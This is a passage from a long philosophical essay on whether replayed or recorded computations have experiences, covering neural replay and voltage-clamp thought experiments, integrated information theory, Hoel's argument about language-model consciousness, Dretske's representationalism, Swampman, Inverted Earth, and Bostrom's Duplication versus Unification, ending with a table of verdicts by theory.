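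Checking can't be enough either. A film projector could compare its surroundings and its own last frame with a list at every step, and stop if anything was wrong, but each new frame would still come from the film. Mallah presumably requires the current state to help produce the next one, as well as to permit it.

In his later paper, Mallah warns against treating a trivial computation as closely related to a complex one. In his example, one row of switches holds an input, and another row is already set to the right output for that input. If the input had been different, someone would have set the second row to the correct output. The output would be right for any input, but in the actual run nothing computes it. We still need a general test for when two computations are closely related.

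### Playing a recording into a brain

Silicon chips preserve the causal relations between neurons and change the material. In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum published a thought experiment that does the opposite. They kept the neurons and their activity, and removed the effects of the neurons on one another. *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), by the same three researchers, summarises it. We can set it out in stages:

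1. Record the exact activity of every neuron in someone's brain, including the voltage inside each cell, during a particular conscious experience.
2. Play the recording back into the same neurons, so that each repeats what it did before.
3. Disconnect the neurons. The recording now dictates what each one does, so they no longer need signals from one another.
4. Scatter the neurons, while each continues to follow its part of the recording.

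If neural activity causes experience, the scattered neurons should have the original experience. Gidon, Aru and Larkum present this as a *reductio ad absurdum*, an argument that rejects an assumption because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

The thought experiment is a problem for the view that firing alone is enough. A computational functionalist can stop at stage 2, for the same reason as in Marchal's film argument. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment* extends the idea by varying how a recorded pattern is physically realised, to draw out readers' differing intuitions about when consciousness and intelligence would disappear. It presents arguments on each side and concludes that it is difficult to state a robust physical basis for either consciousness or intelligence.

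### Five neurons and a clamp

For the 2025 paper, Gidon and colleagues designed a replay that leaves the neurons' effects on one another in place. They simulated a very small visual system with five identical neurons, a to e, arranged in a ring. Each receives signals from the three before it, so d receives them from a, b and c. Two input nodes stand for the lateral geniculate nucleus, a brain region that relays signals from the eyes. One node drives neuron a and the other drives neuron b. Green light turns on both nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only the node for b, and only b fires. Blue light does the same for a.

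The researchers recorded the voltage of every neuron in response to green light. They considered two ways to play the recording back. A *feedforward* replay overwrites each neuron's voltage with the recorded value, whatever the neuron would have done. A *feedback* replay uses a simulated version of the voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device. The clamp constantly compares a neuron's voltage with the recorded value. If they differ, it injects enough current to correct the neuron almost instantly, and if they match, it injects nothing.

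| Light shown | Neurons that fire without the clamp | Neurons that fire with the clamp on | What the clamp adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | All five | The missing input to a and b |
| Red | b | All five | The missing input to a |
| Green | All five | All five | Nothing |

When the light is green, the network's own activity already matches the recording, and the neurons drive one another as they would without the clamp. But the clamp would have forced the same activity under red light or no light, so the network could not have responded differently. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a *counterfactual eraser* because, in this case, it changes only what would have happened under other conditions.

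Gidon and colleagues use the computation of hue as a stand-in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is enough for experience, and they invite readers to substitute a richer one. The simulation shows that a device can block every alternative without injecting any current. It illustrates the argument but doesn't measure anyone's experience, so it can't show whether blocking the alternatives would affect experience.

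The green light must also produce exactly the same spikes at the same times as before, or the clamp will have something to correct. This isn't guaranteed, because the model's input nodes send random series of spikes. In a living brain, molecular noise would differ on each occasion. The researchers say that a replay would have to cancel the new noise's effects on each neuron's voltage and restore those of the old noise. A clamp on a real brain would therefore always have something to correct, but this practical obstacle does not answer the argument.

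### Two ways of doing nothing

The clamp may do nothing because it is off, which Gidon and colleagues call "Nothing type I", or because it is on but has nothing to correct, which they call "Nothing type II". Under green light, the neural activity is identical in both cases. If experience depends on the computation, and the computation depends on the alternatives, then switching on the clamp would alter or remove the subject's experience of green without changing anything the neurons do.

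The clamped network reverses the roles in the guarded playback, where a recording drives the states and the program is on standby. Someone who thinks idle machinery matters could say that the guarded playback has experiences and the clamped network doesn't. That seems backwards, because only the clamped network's states cause one another. If only active causes matter, as Barnes argued about Olympia, the clamped network keeps its experience.

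Gidon and colleagues assume that the clamp leaves the causal relations between neurons intact. On a simple counterfactual account of causation, neuron a's firing causes d to fire only if d would not have fired otherwise. With the clamp on, d would have fired anyway, so a's firing would not count as a cause. The researchers rely instead on a mechanistic account, on which a's signal is a cause because it helps drive d. This account seems right, since someone pushing a stalled car still makes it move even if a friend stands ready to take over.

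A more promising reply is that the clamp isn't part of the system whose experience we're asking about. Mallah had already described a computer in a "straightjacket", where an external monitor would correct any departure from a set sequence but never has to. He proposes leaving the monitor out when we ask what the computer implements, and treating its actions as a fixed series of inputs that happen to change nothing. The computer then carries out a computation closely related to the original, and presumably has the same experience.

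Gidon and colleagues anticipate this reply. They agree that the clamp looks external, since it changes neither the brain's structure nor its molecules. But they argue that a functionalist should ask only whether the functional organisation has changed, and that presenting red light would show that it has. The organisation of the brain and clamp together has changed, but it isn't obvious that the brain's own organisation has, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile even though it wouldn't break if we dropped it. A functionalist who takes this view needs a principled way to decide what belongs to the system, and will then find it hard to include Maudlin's frozen copies of Klara.

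Gidon and colleagues instead conclude that experience may depend on *natural* counterfactuals, which belong to the brain's composition, structure and dynamics and can't be erased without changing one of those. The packed glass is a problem for this proposal too. The clamp prevents the neurons from responding differently to red light, so their natural disposition to do so survives only in the sense that they would respond differently if we removed the clamp. The network's disposition to compute hue survives in the same sense. If the clamp doesn't erase the natural counterfactuals, it is unclear why it should erase the computational ones.

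The location of the replay also matters. Gidon and colleagues imagine a subject who wears glasses that make everything look green, or one whose recording is replayed in the input nodes rather than the cortex. The brain activity could be the same as under the clamp, but the glasses leave the cortex free to respond to any input it might have received, so a functionalist would expect them not to affect the experience of green.

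The clamp resembles a device in a thought experiment that Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones plans to do something immoral, and a hidden device in his brain would make him do it if he changed his mind. He never changes his mind, so the device never acts. Frankfurt concluded that Jones is responsible even though he had no alternative. Gidon and colleagues imagine replacing the device with a counterfactual eraser that monitors every neuron, and ask whether a functionalist could still hold Jones responsible if he might have lost consciousness. The comparison gives some support to focusing on the process that actually operated, but responsibility and experience might depend on different things.

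### Integrated information theory's answer

According to integrated information theory, the clamp could reduce consciousness without doing anything, because the theory ties experience to causal powers. Giulio Tononi and colleagues developed the theory, which uses a quantity called Φ ("phi") to measure how far a system's causal powers over itself belong to the whole, and not just to its separate parts. The calculation starts from a table that gives the probability of going from each possible state of the system to each possible next state, including states the system never enters.

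Suppose two neurons copy each other, so that each takes the value the other had a moment before. The pair goes from 01 to 10 and from 10 to 01, while 00 and 11 stay as they are. Now suppose a clamp forces the pair into the next state in a recording, which is 10. All four states then lead to 10. A pair in 01 still goes to 10, as it would have without the clamp, but its present state no longer affects its next one.

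In the five-neuron network, the clamp restricts the table in the same way, and Gidon and colleagues say that this would dramatically reduce Φ. They argue that under integrated information theory the clamp doesn't count as part of the network, because it works much faster than neurons and responds to small changes in voltage as well as to spikes. The theory also distinguishes a system's causal powers from what causes what on a particular occasion. Φ could be high in a brain whose neurons are all silent, if its causal powers were intact, and would be low in a fully active brain under a clamp.

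So the theory has a consistent answer, and Gidon and colleagues don't regard the clamp as a formal challenge to it. The clamp preserves the system's activity, but the theory is about what the system is. Still, a defender has to accept the counterintuitive consequence that experience could fade while every neuron continued to affect the others as before.

### Why reports can't settle it

In the imagined experiment behind the simulation, the subject presses a button when she consciously sees the light. If we ran it on a real person, the same brain activity would produce the same report, whether the clamp was on or off. Her memories would also be the same, even if we switched the clamp off before asking what she had seen. Showing her red light under the clamp would reveal that she couldn't respond differently, which nobody disputes. We still wouldn't know whether she had experienced green when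 the light was green.

The same difficulty affects tests of theories of consciousness in general. Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised it against integrated information theory in 2019 with the *unfolding argument*. As with Kanai and Ma's unfolded circuit, this involves replacing a *recurrent* network, in which signals can loop back, with a *feedforward* one, in which they can't. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (Hoel, 2026) explains that, according to the argument, we can do this to any recurrent network and keep the same inputs and outputs. The feedforward network has a Φ of zero, even if the recurrent one has a high Φ. If both give the same reports, no experiment that relies on reports could support the theory's claim that only the recurrent network is conscious.

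An unfolded network gives the same report as the original network for every input, while a replay does so only on a run that matches the recording. This makes unfolding a harder case, since even a surprise question wouldn't distinguish the unfolded network from the original.

O'Reilly-Shah and colleagues reply that a fixed feedforward network can't stand in for every recurrent network that changes its own connections as it learns, as brains constantly do. Hoel accepts the result but says it doesn't show whether the recurrence or the learning makes the difference, or whether some other kind of substitute would work.

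Hoel's own argument, which builds on earlier work with Johannes Kleiner, applies to almost any theory. We test a theory by comparing what it predicts a system is experiencing, based on data about the system's workings, with what we infer from the system's reports and behaviour. If we replace the system with one that behaves identically but works differently, the inference stays the same but the prediction may change.

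For theories based on computation, the substitute is a program. Let f be the function from inputs to outputs that a program N computes, and let K(f) be the shortest program that computes f. K(f) always exists, though we may not be able to find it. There are two possibilities:

1. The theory makes different predictions about N and K(f). Their behaviour is identical, so at least one prediction doesn't match what we infer from behaviour, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified.
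2. The theory makes the same prediction about K(f) and every other program that computes f. Then it depends only on f, and N's inner workings are irrelevant. The prediction can never differ from what we infer from behaviour, so no test could falsify the theory. Hoel calls such a theory trivial.

Hoel argues that this is especially serious for language models. A deployed model doesn't keep learning, which makes it much closer than a brain is to substitutes such as a lookup table. He concludes that no testable and non-trivial theory could count these models as conscious, and therefore that they aren't. He thinks a theory that ties consciousness to continual learning could avoid both problems.

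The first possibility assumes that identical behaviour is equally good evidence of experience in both systems, which one can dispute. What we infer from a report depends on what we know about how it was produced. If a loudspeaker plays a recording of someone saying "I'm in pain", nobody infers that the loudspeaker is in pain. If a theory has done well in tests on people, whose reports are fairly good evidence, a mismatch between its predictions and an unusual substitute's reports may only show that those reports are weaker evidence. Hoel could reply that this uses the theory to decide which evidence counts against it. That is a real risk, but we distrust the loudspeaker without relying on any particular theory of consciousness.

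The final step, from what a testable theory could imply to what is true, also needs an assumption. Hoel assumes that a robust scientific theory of consciousness exists. But if there are facts about experience that no experiment could reveal, a system might be conscious even though no testable theory could imply that it is.

It is also unclear how much protection learning gives. A table that lists outputs for single inputs can't imitate a learner, whose answer to the same question changes over time. But a table with an entry for every sequence of inputs, like the counting machine's, could imitate any learner with a finite life and no randomness, although the table would be absurdly large.

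## Whether a computation fed recorded inputs has experiences

Bishop's pruned robot and the clamped network stay active but can no longer respond differently to different inputs. A computation re-run on recorded inputs would still respond differently if those inputs were changed, and it lacks only a connection with its present surroundings.

Suppose the program is a complete emulation of a human brain. On Monday, cameras and microphones in a kitchen supply its inputs while a kettle boils. On Friday, the same program runs again in a storeroom, on a recording of Monday's signals. If Monday's run included an experience of hearing the kettle whistle, did Friday's? One could answer no on the grounds that experience depends on what a system's states are about, and that cutting the link with the kitchen changes what those states are about.

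### Experience as representation

When someone looks at a pumpkin, nothing in their brain turns orange. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, compares the brain with a book, which can tell a story about a coach that turns into a pumpkin without containing one. On his view, the experience represents something as orange and pumpkin-shaped, and the properties it represents completely determine what it is like. Michael Tye and William Lycan also defend theories of this kind, which are called *representational*.

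Many philosophers agree that experiences represent things but doubt that this is all there is to them. Kent Bach points out that things look blurred when you take off your glasses, but they don't look as if their edges have become fuzzy. The blur therefore seems to belong to the experience itself. Dretske replies that nothing in the head becomes blurred, just as the visual cortex doesn't turn pink when someone puts on rose-coloured glasses. On his view, the experience represents sharp edges as fuzzy. But this suggests that a blurred view of a sharp edge could be exactly like a clear view of a fuzzy one, and Bach's point was that the two seem different.

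Block compares hearing something overhead with seeing something overhead. Both experiences represent the same location, but they feel different. Tye answers that only the auditory experience represents the sound's loudness. Dretske adds that an experience might also represent the sense through which the information arrived. He admits that this may be far-fetched. His suggestion also makes the theory very hard to refute, because a defender can treat any difference in what experiences are like as a difference in what they represent.

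The theory works best for hallucinations. Someone who hallucinates a pink rat seems to be aware of something pink, but there is nothing pink in the room or in their brain. Dretske compares this with a radar screen that shows an aircraft approaching from the east when there isn't one. The screen represents a direction and a height that no aircraft has. In the same way, the hallucination represents pinkness and a rat's shape when there is no rat, so it can be exactly like seeing a pink rat.

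On Dretske's theory, an experience can keep its character when it has no object. If the re-run's states still represent what they represented on Monday, then Friday's experience has the same character as Monday's. Friday's experience may not be a hallucination, because Dretske thinks that the object of a representation is whatever stands in the right causal relation to it, and Monday's kettle helped to cause Friday's states. We could describe the re-run as hearing the kettle four days late, but what the experience is like doesn't depend on whether that description is right.

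Whether the states represent the same things depends on their function. Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind* explains how Dretske's 1995 book applies his theory of function to experience. Experiences get their functions from evolution, whereas thoughts get theirs from learning. A child who sees a tree for the first time has the same experience as an adult standing in the same place, but only the adult believes that it is a tree. Dretske compares learning to painting numbers on a blank speedometer dial. The needle already varies with the car's speed, and the numbers make this information usable.

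Not every evolved indicator produces an experience. For example, the early stages of vision register abrupt changes in brightness in a form that nobody notices. Dretske explains this by proposing that information counts as experience only if the animal could learn to use it in forming beliefs.

An emulation copied from a human brain could perhaps inherit the brain's evolved functions, as a copy of the counting program can inherit the original's. A program that people wrote from scratch has no evolved functions to inherit. Dretske holds that gauges and other artefacts have only derived meaning, while experiences need original meaning. On a strict reading, such a program wouldn't have experiences even in a live run, so replacing the camera with a recording wouldn't change whether it has them.

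### Swampman's burned hand

Suppose that Swampman touches a hot stove. He pulls his hand away, swears and runs it under the tap. If experiences depend on evolved functions, he feels nothing, because he has no evolutionary history.

Dretske accepted that biologically identical organisms could have different experiences if their histories differed, and he denied that this conflicts with materialism. Two physically indistinguishable pieces of paper can be photographs of different twins. Like Davidson's comparison with sunburn, this comparison leaves open whether being in pain also depends on history.

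Dretske also tried to explain why the result seems incredible. As Skokowski reports, he distinguished seeing red from being aware that one is having an experience of red. An infant can see red, but being aware of the experience as one of red takes a concept of red. Putnam's twins have different concepts of water and can't tell, so perhaps two people could also have different experiences of a tomato without being able to tell. That might explain how we could overlook a difference between two experiences, but it helps less with Swampman, where the difference is whether a burned hand hurts at all.

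If Davidson and Swampman both burn a hand and only Davidson is in pain, the pain seems to have no part in moving his hand, because both hands move for the same physical reasons. Dretske could answer that Davidson's history explains why a burn is connected to that movement, and that Swampman's connection has no such explanation. But most people think pain makes someone pull their hand away at that moment, however their nerves came to be connected.

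Tye wanted to keep the representational theory and avoid this result. In his version, an experience represents, roughly, whatever it would vary with under optimal conditions. This is a dependence theory, so it needn't involve the past, and Swampman can have experiences as soon as he exists.

Block's 1990 thought experiment *Inverted Earth* challenges representational theories of experience like Tye's. On Inverted Earth, everything has the complementary colour of its colour here, so the sky is yellow. The inhabitants call it "blue", because their colour words are switched too. Someone moves you there while you are asleep and puts colour-inverting lenses in your eyes. When you wake up, you notice no difference, because seeing the yellow sky through the lenses puts your brain in the same state as seeing a blue sky did before. At first that state still represents blue, so you are wrong about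 the sky. After many years among yellow skies, that state has seemingly come to represent yellow. Yet your experience of the sky has presumably stayed the same. If so, content can change while experience doesn't, and the representational theory is false.

A defender of a historical theory can easily reply that the state's function came from evolution on Earth, so it goes on representing blue however long you stay on Inverted Earth. According to *Inverted earth* (2009), Block responded by imagining Swampman making the trip, since he has no evolutionary history to keep the contents of his states fixed. Dretske, unlike Tye, can say that Swampman has no experiences to begin with.

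Another possibility is that the experience does change, slowly, as its content changes. But as Tye himself saw, an experience that changed gradually from blue to yellow through the colours between them would at some point be an experience of, say, green, though nothing in the story would make the state represent green. Tye tried instead to define optimal conditions to cover both a person and their swamp duplicate. To succeed, he would need a reason why Swampman's optimal conditions are the ones on Earth, without lenses, given that Swampman has only just arrived there himself. Bartlett argues in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth* that Inverted Earth is an even bigger problem for this kind of theory than its critics suppose.

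Those who think experience depends only on what is inside the subject, such as Horgan and Tienson, can say that the sky looks the same on both planets and that Swampman's hand hurts. Pautz argues for this view from empirical findings rather than thought experiments. The relevant findings would be cases where differences in experience match differences in brain activity more closely than they match differences in the things perceived. Such cases would count against the claim that experiences simply copy the properties of objects. They count less clearly against Dretske, because everyone scientists have studied has an evolutionary history, so the findings can't show what would happen without one.

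This dispute hardly matters for the emulation in the storeroom, because both sides would say that Friday's re-run on the original machine has the same experience as Monday's run. An internalist says so because the same things happen inside it, and Dretske would say so because its states have the same functions. They would disagree about a computer that lightning assembled in a swamp and that happened to run the same program.

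### Dreams and electrodes

There is good evidence that experience doesn't need present contact with its object. People see kettles in dreams, with their eyes closed and no kettle in the room. People who hallucinate voices hear them when nobody is speaking. Electrical stimulation of the visual part of the brain can make people see flashes of light that aren't there.

Electrical stimulation is better evidence than dreams in one respect, because a patient who is awake can report a flash as it happens, and the experimenter can check whether the reports come and go with the current. People describe their dreams only after waking, so a sceptic can suggest that they made them up then. But during stimulation the rest of the patient's brain is still in ordinary contact with the room, so the flash shows that one experience can occur without its object, but not that a whole mind could do without surroundings.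 Dreams come closer to showing this, although a sleeper's brain still receives signals from the body, and a noise in the street may become part of a dream.

The emulation in the storeroom is more like a dreamer than a patient with an electrode, because none of its inputs come from its surroundings. It also has better inputs than a dreamer, since they arrive in the order a real kitchen produced them. Anyone who says it has no experiences because it has lost contact with the world has to explain why dreamers still have experiences.

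None of this shows that *past* contact is unnecessary. People who dream of kettles have generally seen kettles. We could test whether stimulation produces flashes in someone blind from birth. If it did, that person's experience wouldn't depend on having seen light. But their ancestors saw light, and on Dretske's theory evolution gives visual states their functions. No experiment on humans can remove that history. An artificial system might lack it, but we would have to rely on the system's reports, and Swampman would describe his burned hand just as Davidson would, whether or not he felt pain.

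### Where the input comes from

If dreaming is possible with so little input, perhaps a mind needs none. Standish would disagree, since he thinks a conscious computation needs input from non-computational surroundings, and that noise at a dreaming brain's synapses can serve as that input.

We can test this by emulating a dreaming brain along with its noise. There are three ways to supply the noise:

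- A physical device generates it as the emulation runs.
- A file contains a recording of what the device generated last week.
- A program calculates a series of numbers that happens to be identical to the recording.

The emulation goes through the same states each time, and each state helps to produce the next. On Standish's proposal, the dream occurs when the device supplies the numbers but not when the program does. Whether it occurs with the recording is unclear, because the recorded numbers came from a physical random process but no such process is acting on the emulation now. Whether there is a dream therefore depends on where the numbers come from, even though the same numbers from another source would have had exactly the same effects. This is about as hard to believe as the consequence Maudlin draws from computational functionalism, that a piece of metal that touches nothing can stop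 a toothache.

Noise is also a poor substitute for surroundings. A real kitchen responds to what someone does in it and contains things for their thoughts to be about. Random activity at a synapse does neither, and resembles a kitchen only in that the brain's own program can't predict it.

*Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* describes a mind and its whole environment running inside one cellular automaton, with no input or output. This mind could look at a simulated kettle, reach for it and burn its simulated hand. On this proposal, Standish would have to say that the mind feels nothing, because its kitchen is part of the computation. Yet the emulation in the storeroom might count as having experiences, because its recording came from a kitchen outside the program. This seems to favor the wrong one, since the emulation can't reach for anything.

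### Two runs, one experience or two

Standish also says that, if computationalism is true, running a conscious program again on exactly the same input generates "the same conscious experience". This could mean either that Friday's run produces a second experience just like Monday's, or that both runs produce a single experience.

Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, calls these views *Duplication* and *Unification*. On Duplication, two brains in identical states have two experiences that are exactly alike, while on Unification they have one experience with two physical bases. The views disagree about the number of experiences, not the number of people, since one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one. Bostrom defends Duplication in three ways.

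One argument against Unification is ethical. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. On Unification, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason not to make it. Bostrom finds this implausible, and thinks it would be far more so in an infinite universe. If there are infinitely many planets, and random processes have some chance of producing a brain in any given state, then every possible brain state almost certainly exists somewhere. On Unification, every possible pain would then already exist, so nobody could ever add to it.

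Another argument against Unification is that it would make our measurements useless as evidence. In such a universe, some observers measure the background temperature of space as 2.7 K, and others, through some fault, measure it as 3.1 K. If the true temperature is 2.7 K, far more observers get that reading, so if we get it too, we have reason to think it is right. On Unification, though, each exact experience of reading 2.7 K or 3.1 K exists only once, so the right reading would be no more common than the wrong one.

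Bostrom's third argument is that Unification makes your experience depend on brains that have no connection to you. On this view, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight because it has entered a state that no brain has been in before, and stop at 10:34 because it has entered a state that some distant brain was in long ago.

A defender of Unification would reply that, in the last case, your experience doesn't stop at 10:34, and that the distant brain also produces it. In a 2008 mailing-list reply, a writer who signs himself Bruno calls the ethical argument wishful thinking, since a view can be true even if it has terrible consequences for ethics. He also thinks that our actions would still matter if every experience occurs, because some histories would be rarer than others. But it is hard to see how one history could be rarer than another, in a way that matters for ethics,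 if all copies of a history count as one. The argument about evidence seems to me the strongest, although it assumes that we should reason as if our own experience were typical of all those that occur.

The only explicit defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by Arnold Zuboff. In *One Self* (Zuboff, 1990), he imagines that you and a duplicate lie unconscious side by side while someone exchanges your bodies bit by bit. No single exchange seems to move you to the other side, but by the end you and your duplicate seem to have changed places. Zuboff concludes that one person was in both places all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. There are two functioning brains at every moment of the exchange, and he sees no reason to count fewer than two experiences if both are awake.

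### Splitting a computer in two

If two computers have two experiences, we can ask when the second experience begins. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program, and splits it lengthwise:

1. Current flows along each wire.
2. We imagine a plane running down the middle of the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. We slide a thin sheet of insulation into the plane.
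4. We pull the two halves apart.

Bostrom imagines dividing every component of a running computer in half with insulation, which leaves two computers running the same program. He argues that the second experience must begin when the insulation goes in, because imagining a plane through the components changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates machines that already work independently. Before the insulation went in, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, the current would have gone round it through the lower half, but afterwards it couldn't. Bostrom concludes that something like counterfactual dependence determines how many minds there are.

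But no current was crossing the plane, so the insulation doesn't change the current's path. If it creates a second toothache, an idle object has made a difference to experience, and Maudlin's argument applies again. Someone who accepts Maudlin's Supervenience must say that there were either two toothaches before the insulation went in or only one after. The first answer makes it hard to explain why there weren't three or four, since we can imagine as many planes as we like. The second implies that a second toothache either appears only when the halves move apart or never appears.

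By Bostrom's test, the re-run seems to count as a second experience. If we changed the recording in the storeroom, Friday's run would compute something different without affecting Monday's run. The state playback fails this test because it computes nothing of its own.

Bostrom also considers a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output with probability 0.99. Over a thousand operations, the chance of no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If each gate consists of a reliable core and a separate device that sometimes disables it, an error-free run in which no core was disabled is an ordinary implementation of the program. If some cores were disabled and their gates gave the right outputs by luck, the run only mimics the program.

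A harder case is a gate with no reliable mechanism underneath, which has only a basic tendency to give the right output 99% of the time. We could lower that figure in small steps until the output no longer depends on the input. There is no obvious point at which experience would stop. Nor should the experience lose parts or become fainter, because the machine goes through the same states in every run without errors. Bostrom proposes that the *quantity* of experience falls instead. A machine might have 0.85 of an experience, which would feel exactly like a whole one. There would be less pain in the same way that there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two people do.

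The idea that an experience can vary in quantity without varying in quality is strange, but it offers another answer to Bishop. As he deletes unused paths from the robot's program, the quantity of its experience of red might decrease while the red stays just as bright, so the robot wouldn't notice any change. This answer doesn't explain why a path that the robot never takes should affect the quantity.

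### Replays and cached minds

People have argued about these cases on mailing lists and forums since at least the 1990s. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Subjective counterfactuals*, imagines a conscious Turing machine and a record of its run. The machine runs again, and at each step it both reads the next state from the record and calculates it from its current state. He describes several ways of combining the two.

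| | If the recorded and calculated states agree | If they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the calculation | Uses the recorded state | Uses the recorded state |
| Correct the calculation | Uses the calculated state | Uses the recorded state |
| "Machine Q" | Uses the recorded state | Uses the calculated state |

If the record is accurate, it always agrees with the calculation, so all three machines go through the same states and do the same calculations. The machine that corrects its calculation is like the clamped network, because it works normally but couldn't have departed from the record. Machine Q is like a guarded playback, except that its program runs at every step instead of standing by.

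Only the correcting machine has experiences if experience requires each state to produce the next, while only machine Q has them if experience requires counterfactual correctness. Yudkowsky felt that machine Q must be conscious, but he could not say why a result that the machine never uses should matter. He also thought that causal connections are a matter of counterfactuals and that counterfactuals are subjective, and he had no theory that avoided both problems. Barnes's kind of answer treats causes as active and counterfactuals as only a guide to them. It would avoid making causal connections subjective, but it would make machine Q unconscious.

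Hal Finney (1999) replied the next day that the question has no meaning. If you were a program that someone ran many times, and you thought "this is the third run", you would think it on every run and nearly always be wrong. You could not tell from your experience whether you were in the original run or a replay. Finney concluded that there is no subjective fact about whether a replay is conscious, and so no objective fact either. He said the same about whether a second run adds anything.

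A replay could differ from the original computation in having no experience, even though no one could detect this difference from inside. If replays have no experience, nobody is in one wondering about it. Likewise, a person with a headache can't tell from it whether someone in the next room has one too, but there may still be two headaches. In a later message, Finney allowed that a machine whose every step was random might be conscious if by luck it ran a whole mind. He thought our intuitions are no guide to events so improbable. On Bostrom's account, such a machine would have no experience, because its components have no tendency to take the right steps.

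The forum post *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* turns the question into one about harm, with a series of cases:

- A: Someone tortures John Smith, then restores him to exactly how he was before.
- B: Someone runs an emulation of his brain under torture for ten seconds, over and over.
- C: Someone stores every step of that emulation on disk and loads the steps into memory in order.
- D: As in C, but an encryption program has scrambled every step, and the short key is lost.
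- E: As in D, but the key is random and as long as the data.

A seems clearly wrong. E seems harmless, because it just writes random-looking data into memory. The post finds no good place to draw a line between them. The storage needed is enormous but not unthinkable. Ten seconds take 1.2 million terabytes, at one byte for each of 120 trillion synapses, a thousand times a second.

In case E, some key would turn the same data into a recording of John Smith on the happiest day of his life. The data alone don't determine which recording it is, any more than a rock's states determine which program it runs. In case D, only one key gives a sensible result, so the data determine the recording in principle, though nobody could find that key in practice. This difference is real, but it is hard to see how it could determine whether anyone is in pain.

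Several readers drew the line between B and C, because the torture happened when the computer calculated it. On this view, producing the results was wrong, but loading them adds little or nothing. This seems the best place to draw the line, since the states stop causing one another there. But there are many cases between B and C. An emulation could use a table to look up the next state of the whole brain, one region or one neuron, and calculate the rest. One reader thought that experience occurs again on every run if the tables cover only single neurons or small groups, but probably not if they cover the whole brain. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* tentatively takes the other side. It counts a playback as conscious because the computer's memory goes through the same states for the same length of time, but it doesn't count the same data stored on a disk.

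These answers give very different totals. Suppose a laboratory runs a painful emulation once on live inputs, re-runs it nine times on the recording, and then plays back the states ninety times.

| | Duplication | Unification |
|---|---|---|
| The right states are enough | 100 experiences of pain | 1 |
| Each state must help to cause the next | 10 | 1 |

Under Unification, only the first run does harm, and even that run adds no harm if an identical brain exists elsewhere in the universe. Under Duplication, the nine re-runs are as bad as harming nine more people. Whether the laboratory can avoid further harm by storing results instead of recalculating them depends on which row is right. The same question applies to benefits. One reader of the forum post worried about a future system that emulates happy people but saves computation by looking up most of their states. If playbacks have no experience,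 the system could replace these people's lives with records without anyone noticing.

One can also accept Duplication but deny that two identical experiences count twice as much as one. A comment on *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* raises this as a separate, ethical question. It may be reasonable to think that a second identical copy of a good life adds less than a different good life would. The parallel claim about torture is much harder to believe, because the second victim suffers just as much whether or not there was a first.

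### Verdicts on the four runs

The program in the table below emulates a human brain and has inherited the brain's functions. We assume that the live run has whatever content and experience a computation can have. In the guarded playback, the checking device reads Monday's tape.

Dretske's theory of experience is hard to apply to playbacks. On his view, an electrode can cause an experience by triggering a state with the right function, so perhaps a recording that drives the original registers could too. But he also requires that an experience be able to supply information to beliefs, and in a playback no state supplies information to another. Tye's theory is also hard to apply, because it is unclear whether optimal conditions for a playback include disconnecting the recording.

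| Theory | Live run | Re-run on recorded inputs | State playback | Guarded playback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | | | | |
| Information | About Friday's surroundings | About Monday's | About Monday's | About Monday's |
| Asymmetric dependence (Fodor) | Yes | The same | None, if we hold only the playback mechanism fixed | Depends on which parts we hold fixed |
| Acquired function (Millikan, Neander) | About Friday's surroundings | The same, but mostly false | As in the re-run, if it drives the original registers | As in the state playback |
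| Conceptual role (Block) | Narrow content | The same | None of its own | Unclear |
| Structure in use (Shea) | Yes | The same | None, unless something uses the states | None, unless something uses the states |
| Phenomenal intentionality | Yes, if it has experiences | The same | Only if it has experiences | Only if it has experiences |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Beliefs | Beliefs | Few or none | Beliefs |
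| **Experience** | | | | |
| The right sequence of states is enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each state must help to cause the next | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The right states and counterfactual correctness are enough | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Representation by evolved function (Dretske) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Representation under optimal conditions (Tye) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
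| Input from non-computational surroundings (Standish) | Yes | Only if a recording counts as such input | No | No |
| Integrated information theory | Depends on the hardware | As in the live run, on the same hardware | Depends on the hardware | Depends on the hardware |
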